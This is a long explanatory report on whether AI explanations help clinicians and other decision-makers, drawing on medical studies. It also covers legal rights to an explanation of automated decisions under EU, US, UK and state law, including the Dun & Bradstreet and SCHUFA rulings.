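In ten cases, He and colleagues then replaced the explanations with nonsense without telling the clinicians. They shuffled the factors and their effects, so a factor might appear to raise the dose when it should lower it, and experts checked that the results could not apply even to a rare patient. The benefit of the AI's help shrank and in some cases turned into a loss, especially for the junior clinicians.

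This was a very small test, and the researchers measured benefit with a score that combined accuracy and confidence, so it does not show how far off anyone's insulin dose would have been. Some clinicians may have sensibly lost confidence because they noticed the nonsense. But the result is a warning for hospitals that add explanations to a system that already works, because a bad explanation might lead doctors to make worse use of a good recommendation.

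### What the reviews find

*Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 health professionals. Thirteen of the studies measured how explanations affected performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and made it worse in two. In three studies, explanations were particularly harmful when the AI was wrong, because they led more people to accept its mistakes.

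Ud Din and colleagues' review of 51 medical imaging studies overstates what explanations achieved. It reports that explanations improved decisions in 23 of the 34 studies that measured them, but it counts the neurosurgeons among those successes. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5%, and 5.2 of those 6 percentage points came from the AI's answer alone.

The studies also tend to be small, with ten or fewer clinicians in about two-thirds of them, and Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight as having a low risk of bias. In one small study, *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026), three radiologists raised their accuracy from 96.7% to 99.9% and took about 25% less time when they saw heat maps. But they were looking at the same scans for a second time, so familiarity may explain some of the improvement, and three people are too few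 to show how radiologists in general would do.

The reviewers found much better evidence that explanations make clinicians trust AI than that they help clinicians reject its wrong answers. Trust or confidence rose in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it. Only six studies directly tested whether explanations made clinicians less likely to accept wrong answers, and only two found that they did. More trust is good for patients only if clinicians reserve it for cases where the AI is right.

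### Why the results differ

One reason is that explanations differ in how much work they save. In 2023 Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefit of being right. They tested this in five experiments in which a total of 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard to solve but the explanation was easy to check.

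Anyone can check a highlighted route through a maze by tracing it to see whether it hits a wall. A heat map on a brain scan is harder to use to check an AI's answer. Suppose a surgeon needs three minutes to grade a tumor and one minute to study the map. If the map isn't enough to determine the grade, she still has to examine the whole scan, so checking the AI takes four minutes, one more than grading the tumor without the map. She may reasonably skip the map, or she may accept the AI's answer because the map highlights the tumor and looks sensible.

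The dermatologists' explanations were probably easier to use because they named a feature and marked it, so a dermatologist could look at that spot and judge whether the feature was there. The amount of detail may also matter. An earlier experiment by Chanda's group showed every explanation the model produced, including low-confidence ones, and the explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over the AI's answers alone. The later experiment showed only the highest-confidence explanations, but its model was also more accurate, so the shorter explanations may not account for all of the difference.

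Expertise affects how well people can check an explanation, but it does not predict who will benefit. Jackson and colleagues found that AI helped experts and non-experts about equally in nine studies, helped non-experts more in six and helped experts more in two. Junior doctors have more to gain from good advice but may be less able to recognize bad advice, as the insulin test suggests. One study in their review found that when the AI was uncertain, explanations helped experts but not non-experts. An expert who sees a weak reason for an uncertain answer may know what else to look for. But Chanda and colleagues found no relationship between dermatologists' years of experience and how much explanations helped them.

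Time pressure gives people another reason not to check the AI's answers. Jackson and colleagues describe an experiment in which time limits made clinicians less accurate on their own. With AI, they relied on its answers and did as well as clinicians without a time limit. This helps when the AI is right, but on a busy ward the same reliance would let its mistakes through. Explanations also take time to read. Even when the dermatologists agreed with the AI, their eyes paused an average of 16.7 times per image with explanations and 14.2 times without.

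### Explainability pitfalls

*Explainability pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2024) distinguishes pitfalls, which are unintended harmful effects of explanations, from dark patterns, which are designs that deliberately trick people. For example, a lender that shows borrowers an impressive but empty explanation to stop them complaining is using a dark pattern. If the lender is honestly trying to inform borrowers but the explanation leads them to trust the model too much, that is a pitfall.

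Their main example comes from an earlier experiment in which people imagined being stranded space explorers and watched three robots fetch supplies across a field of boulders and lava. The robots all took the same actions but explained them differently. One gave reasons in ordinary language, another only stated what it was doing, and the third displayed Q-values, which are numerical estimates of how good each possible action was. The Q-values did not show why one action was better than another, and nobody told the participants what the numbers were.

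The researchers included the numbers only for comparison and did not expect them to impress anyone. But participants with a background in AI associated them with logical thinking and rated that robot as more intelligent, although they also found it the hardest to understand. Some thought they could use the numbers later to correct its behavior, but the numbers were not detailed enough for that. Participants without such a background thought the robot was intelligent because they couldn't understand the numbers. A loan officer shown a column of SHAP values could make either mistake.

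An explanation can also be convincing because it matches what the reader already believes. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) warn in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* that this can create an illusion of understanding. A doctor may follow bad advice because the explanation agrees with her own view of the disease, even though the model reached its answer differently. Ud Din and colleagues cite a study of 27 ophthalmologists who often overestimated how well they understood an AI's explanations, so we can't reliably detect the problem by asking doctors whether an explanation is clear.

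The insulin system shows how developers could cause this by accident. He and colleagues had doctors review the system's explanations, and added rules until the explanations agreed with medical knowledge. In one case, a patient's insulin had been cut from 6 units to 3, and his blood sugar had then risen. In the original explanation, this combination counted as a reason to lower the next dose. That makes no medical sense, so the researchers added a rule to make it count as a reason to raise the dose.

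The rule changed the explanation but not the model that recommends the dose. If the original explanation was inaccurate, the rule corrected it. But if the model did treat the combination as a reason for less insulin, the new explanation would hide a dangerous fault. After all the rules were in place, experts judged 74.3% of the listed reasons fully correct, up from 52.5%. They judged whether the reasons made medical sense, not whether they were the model's actual reasons for the dose.

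Martens and colleagues list seven ways an explanation can be bad. It can be unfaithful, irrelevant, unstable, incoherent, unnecessary or cherry-picked, or it can reveal private or confidential information. Some of these faults are easier to notice than others. A borrower who needed to earn only $200 more to be approved knows that a list of 100 features is no use to her, but she has no way to tell that a short, clear reason is unfaithful.

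Ehsan and Riedl suggest designing explanations that make people stop and think, for example by prompting them to consider what would have changed the AI's answer. They also recommend more research with different kinds of users, and training for designers and users. The proposals are sensible, but Ehsan and Riedl do not test them in their article.

### Is tested accuracy enough?

Some writers conclude that doctors need reasons for each output less than they need evidence that the system works. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine already accepts this for drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, because experience and trials had shown that it worked.

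Breast screening provides strong evidence for this view. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual reading, and reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Cancers found between screenings, which the radiologists may have missed, were no more common with AI. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, but a hospital can learn from it that AI-supported screening finds more cancers, even without knowing why the model flagged a particular mammogram.

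Test results can mislead hospitals whose patients or conditions differ from those in the test. The Epic sepsis model performed worse than its supplier's figures suggested when researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on their own patients. An accurate model may also fail to make doctors more accurate. In a trial that Sánchez describes, doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, although the model alone scored 92%. Hospitals therefore need to test doctors and the AI working together.

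*Putting explainable AI in context* (Theunissen and Browning, 2022) argues that accuracy figures and explanations of individual outputs both have limits. It says doctors need an "institutional explanation", an account of why they should rely on the system in their own work. This would cover what the developers assumed, how they measured accuracy and who checks the system for failures. For instance, a heat map might not reveal that a skin cancer model was tested almost entirely on pale skin, but a doctor who knows this has a reason to distrust the model for a patient with dark skin.

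Testing is better supported than explaining each output as a way to protect patients from over-reliance. The best trials show that patients benefit, while experiments with explanations often show no improvement. But testing can't fully replace explanations. The pneumonia models scored well on held-back records, and researchers discovered the dangerous asthma rule only because one model was readable. A trial might also have revealed the rule, but possibly only after doctors had sent asthma patients home. And a patient whose insurer stops paying for a nursing home needs a reason she can dispute, even if the insurer's tool is accurate on average.

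### Fitting the explanation to its reader

If explanations fail because they don't suit the people who use them, developers could start by finding out what those people need. *Are we trusting AI too much?* (Gould, 2025), a University of Surrey press release, presents a framework for this called SAGE, which stands for settings, audience, goals and ethics. Developers consider where people will use an explanation, who they are, what they want to do with it and what ethical issues it raises. If a bank blocks a suspicious card payment, a fraud analyst might need to see at once how the payment differs from the customer's usual spending, while the customer might only need to know which payment it was and how to confirm it.

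In *Real-World Efficacy of Explainable Artificial Intelligence using the SAGE Framework*, Mill, Garn and Turner (2024) applied SAGE to card fraud. They built a realistic scenario from two outside sources and used SAGE to decide what an explanation should contain. They report that the resulting explanations met real-world requirements better than established methods. However, they used a "functionally-grounded" evaluation, which measures the properties of an explanation without having people make decisions with it. So there is no evidence yet that SAGE helps analysts catch more fraud or block fewer honest customers.

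Researchers have tested other designs on clinicians. Ud Din and colleagues describe a "judicial" format that presents evidence for and against a diagnosis, which improved accuracy in a study of ten clinicians. It resembles the two-sided arguments that made people least likely to accept a chatbot's wrong answers. In another study, 16 clinicians saw similar past cases instead of a heat map, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. Both designs make clinicians compare possibilities before they decide, which may be why they limited over-reliance better.

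Ud Din and colleagues consider such example-based explanations more promising than heat maps, but the strongest study they cite for this does not show that these explanations improve diagnosis. It randomly assigned 118 people, none of them medical experts, to different explanations and found that they trusted and liked counterfactual images more than two kinds of heat map.

The dermatologists' system is a better-tested example of fitting an explanation to its reader. It used their own diagnostic features, and 76 of them tried it. It improved accuracy by only 2.8 percentage points, and the test used images of moles and melanomas without the patient information a doctor would normally have. None of the 51 studies in the review followed doctors long enough to show whether they keep reading explanations once the system has become routine.

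## What explanation can a person demand?

A person's legal right to an explanation depends on where they live, what the decision was about and often how large a part software played in it. European law gives the broadest right, defined in a case that began with the refusal of a phone contract worth €10 a month.

### The Dun & Bradstreet case

A mobile phone company in Austria turned down a customer, known in the court papers as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she could not afford the payments. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the agency told her it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The score it sent her suggested very good credit, which is hard to reconcile with a refusal over €10 a month.

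CK complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that a trade secret exempted it from disclosing more, and lost in October 2019. It still gave her no new information. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided that she had already received enough information, so she took the city to court.

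The Vienna court asked an expert what the agency would have to disclose. The expert's list included the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had given CK on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. So that CK could check all this, the expert also wanted a list of scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, how much of this the agency had to disclose under European law. The Court of Justice answered on February 27, 2025, more than five years after CK had won her case.

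### What the company must explain

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when software alone makes a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Legal scholars argued for years over whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, because the word "explanation" appears only in the regulation's preamble. The Court of Justice ruled that it does, reasoning that people also have a right to contest such decisions and can't do so effectively without understanding the reasons for them.

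The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. The word "actually" means the explanation must be faithful, so a plausible account of a different calculation would not be enough. If the agency's real profile of CK differed from the favorable score it sent her, the agency has to explain the difference.

A company can't meet the requirement by handing over its algorithm, because the Court said that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. This rules out publishing a scoring formula that most borrowers can't understand. The Court also ruled that a company must explain its system even if it is complex, so a lender that chooses an opaque model risks being unable to comply.

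The judges suggested that, for a credit profile, it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, so the company could still choose a change that reveals nothing about an error in its records.

The opening words of Article 15(1) separately entitle CK to see the personal data the agency used, and the Court said this right extends to the profile the agency generated. The data may be more useful than the explanation to someone trying to overturn a decision, since it could reveal a wrong entry.

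The Court did not adopt the expert's list. CK has no automatic right to the formula or to other people's scores, so she can't easily test whether the agency's account is true.

### Trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if this would reveal a business or trade secret. The Court of Justice ruled that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion, because someone has to weigh the interests in each case.

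A company that claims an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much of it the person may see. The same procedure applies if an explanation would expose other people's personal data. For example, if an agency claims that its scoring weights are secret, the authority could examine them, check that the agency's plain-language account matches them, and give the applicant only the account.

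This compromise is sensible because it takes the decision away from the company, which has an obvious interest in secrecy, and gives the material to someone who could detect a false explanation. But it depends on an authority with the time and expertise to examine it, and the applicant may have to start a legal dispute to get that far. Trade secrets can also still be withheld, since the Court said only that protecting them must not lead to a refusal to provide any information at all.

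### Credit scores as decisions

A scoring company could easily avoid Article 15(1)(h) if it were enough to say that it only calculates a number and leaves the decision to someone else. SafeRent made that argument about Mary Louis's tenancy, as did SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, before the Court of Justice in a case decided in December 2023.

A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA about the data behind her score. SCHUFA told her the score and described in general terms how it calculated scores. It declined to say which information it had used or how much each item counted, citing trade secrecy, and pointed out that its customers made the lending decisions.

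The judges ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, they reasoned, the law would have a gap. The borrower could not demand an explanation from the bureau, because the bureau had made no decision, or get one from the lender, which generally didn't know how the bureau had calculated the score.

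The ruling places the duty on the company that has the information. In Europe, SafeRent's argument would probably have failed, because the property manager had set a cut-off and applied it to Louis's score. In other cases, it is less clear how strongly a lender must rely on a score for the duty to apply. If a bank approves a third of the people with low scores after reading their files, its staff may be exercising real judgment, and the bureau could argue that its score was only one consideration.

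### Europe's three rights

Two newer laws cover decisions that people help make. The revised Consumer Credit Directive, adopted in 2023, applies to most consumer loans up to €100,000 other than mortgages. The AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, grants a right to an explanation in Article 86.

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | AI Act, Article 86 |
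|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Made solely by automated means, with legal or similarly significant effects | Credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | Based on a listed high-risk AI system, with significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights |
| Who must explain | The company responsible for the automated decision, which may be a credit bureau | The lender | The organization using the system |
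| What they must explain | The procedure and principles actually applied, and the likely consequences | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Applies from | May 25, 2018 | November 20, 2026, through national laws | August 2, 2026, with little practical effect so far |

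Suppose a loan officer reads an AI system's recommendation, examines the application herself and refuses the loan. The GDPR right may not apply, because a person made the decision. Under the directive, the applicant can still demand a clear explanation from the lender, give their side, and ask for a review of both the assessment and the decision. The lender must also tell the applicant that it used automated processing and how to contest the result.

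The directive would probably not have helped CK, since an ordinary phone contract paid for month by month is not a credit agreement.

Article 86 covers a wider range of decisions, including many about jobs, education and public benefits. According to agentliability-eu's *EU AI Act Article 86*, an unofficial guide for companies, the article applies even when a person reviews the AI's output. The organization that uses the system, rather than its supplier, must provide the explanation. But Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so borrowers are more likely to use the GDPR or the directive.

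### Has the EU postponed Article 86?

The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act has not formally been postponed. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which define high-risk systems and set out the main duties of the companies that make and use them. Those sections will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the systems listed in Annex III, such as those used for hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter and the regulation does not amend it, so it has applied since the Act's general starting date of August 2, 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the same dates.

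In practice, though, the right will probably be of little use before December 2027. It applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed. An applicant could argue that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists, but a company could reasonably reply that no system on the list legally counts as high-risk yet.

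Organizations may also lack the information they need to explain a decision. They are supposed to get it from the supplier's instructions for use, but the EU postponed Section 2, which requires suppliers to provide those instructions.

Many high-risk systems may be exempt even after the 2027 deadline, because the Act will apply to those already on the market by then only if their design changes significantly. Under the amending regulation, selling a single unit before the deadline exempts later units of the same type and model. An employer could therefore buy a hiring tool in 2029 that first went on sale before the deadline, and the applicants it rejected might have no right under Article 86. Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* called this "a structural gap in the law" while the EU was still negotiating the delay. Suppliers and users of systems intended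 for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 whether or not the design changes, so people who claim benefits may eventually be better protected than people who apply for jobs.

A person rejected by software alone doesn't have to wait for any of this, because the GDPR right has applied all along. The Dutch regulator relied on the GDPR when it fined Uber.

### Refused credit in the United States

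The United States has no general federal right to an explanation of an AI decision, but it has required lenders to give reasons since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must state its specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023) quotes the requirement that the reasons "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score. If Louis had been applying for a loan, a letter with only her score and the cut-off would have broken the rule.

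The duty covers every refusal, whether a clerk or a neural network made the decision, but it requires less detail than the European right. The official commentary on Regulation B says a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against someone, so "length of residence" can be a sufficient reason. It also advises that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The refused applicant in the loan example might receive a letter that cites her income and missed payment, but she would not learn from it that fixing either one would have got her the loan.

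Lenders also have some freedom in choosing which reasons to list. The commentary allows them to compare the applicant's points on each factor, such as income or length of employment, with the average for people who barely passed or with the average for all applicants.

| Comparison group | Average for income | Average for employment | Larger shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who barely passed | 20 | 16 | Income (10 points) |
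| All applicants | 14 | 22 | Employment (10 points) |

Both methods are legitimate ways to describe the same scorecard. With only two factors, the letter could list both, but with 20, the lender's choice of method could determine which four the applicant hears about. The choice of a reference applicant had the same effect on Shapley values.

### The circular of May 2026

The CFPB, which enforces these rules, issued two circulars on lenders' use of AI but withdrew both on May 12, 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). In the first, issued in 2022 and quoted by the ABA Banking Journal (2022), the bureau said that lenders could not excuse a failure to give reasons by saying their technology was "too complicated or opaque to understand." The second, CFPB (2023), dealt with lenders that tick reasons on a sample form even when these are not the model's actual reasons. If an algorithm refused someone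 because of her profession, for example, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an acceptable reason.

According to *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), a column by the head of a risk-management company, the CFPB returned to the subject on May 5, 2026. It reportedly told lenders in Circular 2026-03 that they must give specific, accurate reasons even if their model is proprietary or uninterpretable.

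There is good reason to doubt that this circular exists. The CFPB's *Recent updates* list showed no such circular in early December 2026, and in 2025 the bureau withdrew the document that set up its system of circulars. The list is not conclusive, since some entries have no title and it may not include circulars. But the column's description closely matches the withdrawn Circular 2022-03, so the column may refer to that one by mistake. Lenders should not cite the 2026 circular as current guidance unless the bureau confirms it.

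The uncertainty makes little difference to borrowers, because the duty to give specific and accurate reasons comes from the statute and Regulation B, and withdrawing the circulars changed neither.

### What the Regulation B rule changed

The CFPB changed Regulation B with a rule that took effect on July 21, 2026. According to the bureau's summary, the rule covers unintentional discrimination, statements that discourage people from applying, and special credit programs for disadvantaged groups. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that opposes the rule, confirms in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the rule did not change the section on refusal notices.

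The rule may nevertheless make those notices less useful. Under the old Regulation B, a neutral-looking practice could be unlawful if it harmed a protected group disproportionately, unless the lender had a legitimate business need that it could not meet in a less harmful way. Under the new text, the Act does not provide for this "effects test", and a neutral factor counts as discrimination only if the lender designed or used it as a proxy, intending to favor or disadvantage a group. The bureau also went ahead with its plan to stop using statistics to look for unintended bias, as Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) reported.

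A lender's refusal letter might cite a gap in a woman's employment that was due to maternity leave. Before July, she could have used the letter to start a claim that this factor unfairly excluded women. Now she would also need evidence of what the lender intended, which a list of reasons is unlikely to contain.

NCLC points out that claims based on unequal effects are still possible for mortgages under the Fair Housing Act, and for other loans under some state laws. Courts may also reject the bureau's reading of the statute. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed with three other organizations, challenges the rule in federal court. According to NCLC, the lawsuit did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case is pending.

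### The UK, California and Colorado

The UK loosened its restrictions on automated decisions through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main provisions on the subject took effect in February 2026. Organizations can now let software make most significant decisions by itself, though stricter rules apply to sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about such decisions and let them comment, contest the result and get a person to intervene. People in the UK also keep a right of access modeled on the GDPR's. British courts may take the Dun & Bradstreet ruling into account but don't have to follow it.

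Under California regulations approved in 2025, businesses have until January 1, 2027 to comply with new rules on automated decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and health care. People will be able to ask how the technology processed their information and how the business used the output to decide about them. The rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgment. They also exempt much of the financial data that banks hold, so they may add little for someone refused a bank loan.

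Colorado passed a broader law in 2024. It would have required businesses to state the main reasons for a harmful decision and how the AI system contributed to it. Businesses would also have had to let people correct wrong data and appeal to a human reviewer. The legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 2026, and state officials then worked on a narrower replacement, so the 2024 text is not a reliable guide to what a Colorado resident can demand.

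### Explanation or justification?

All these laws treat an explanation as worth having, but some scholars think they require the wrong thing. Górski argues that the law needs a justification for a decision, which a technical explanation of the model does not provide. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu also put justifiability first.

Their view is clearly persuasive when the reason is unacceptable, as for the 65-year-old refused because of age. A correct refusal is a harder test. Suppose the applicant in the loan example does have a low income and a missed payment, the lender's standard is sensible, and she would have defaulted, but the lender tells her only that it has refused her.

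If a justification only has to exist, the lender has done nothing wrong. It could defend its standard to a regulator, and the applicant is no worse off than she should be. But she can't tell whether the lender made a mistake in her case. If the lender must give her the justification, it has to say something like "we don't lend to people with a low income who have recently missed a payment, and our records show both." This includes a claim about what produced the decision. Without that claim, a lender could give a respectable reason that played no part in the decision. iTutorGroup, for instance, could have told a 56-year-old woman that other applicants had more experience. Justifying a particular refusal therefore also requires a faithful explanation, though a short one can be enough.

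Other philosophers defend explanation as a condition of fair procedure. Kate Vredenburgh argued in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that to look after their own interests, people need to understand how institutions make decisions about them. On this view, the lender wrongs the applicant by not explaining the refusal, even though it was correct, because she cannot check it or plan her next step.

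This is the most convincing account of why a correct refusal still calls for a reason, but it leaves open how much explanation is enough. Carefully explaining every refused €10 phone contract would cost money, which other customers would end up paying. Many explanations also fail to improve people's understanding or decisions. The argument supports giving her the data, the main reasons and a way to respond, all of which are fairly cheap, but it gives much weaker support for a page of feature attributions.

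A different objection is that using a machine creates no special duty to explain a decision. John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that people often hold algorithms to a higher standard than human decision-makers, whose thinking is also opaque. A loan officer may sincerely give a reason that had little to do with her decision. By this argument, an applicant refused by an algorithm is owed whatever explanation a loan officer would have owed her.

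US credit law gives every refused applicant a right to the principal reasons, whether a person or software made the decision. Under the GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) would not have required an explanation if an employee of the phone company had read CK's file and turned her down. That difference is hard to defend from CK's point of view, but it is a better reason to extend the right to people refused by humans than to take it away from people refused by software. The two kinds of decision also differ in practice, because an applicant can ask a loan officer a follow-up question, and one officer's bad habit affects fewer people than a fault in a score that thousands of lenders buy.

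European and American law both come closest to the fair-procedure view, because neither requires people to show that a refusal was wrong before they have a right to reasons. CK, for example, won in 2019 without having to prove she could afford €10 a month.
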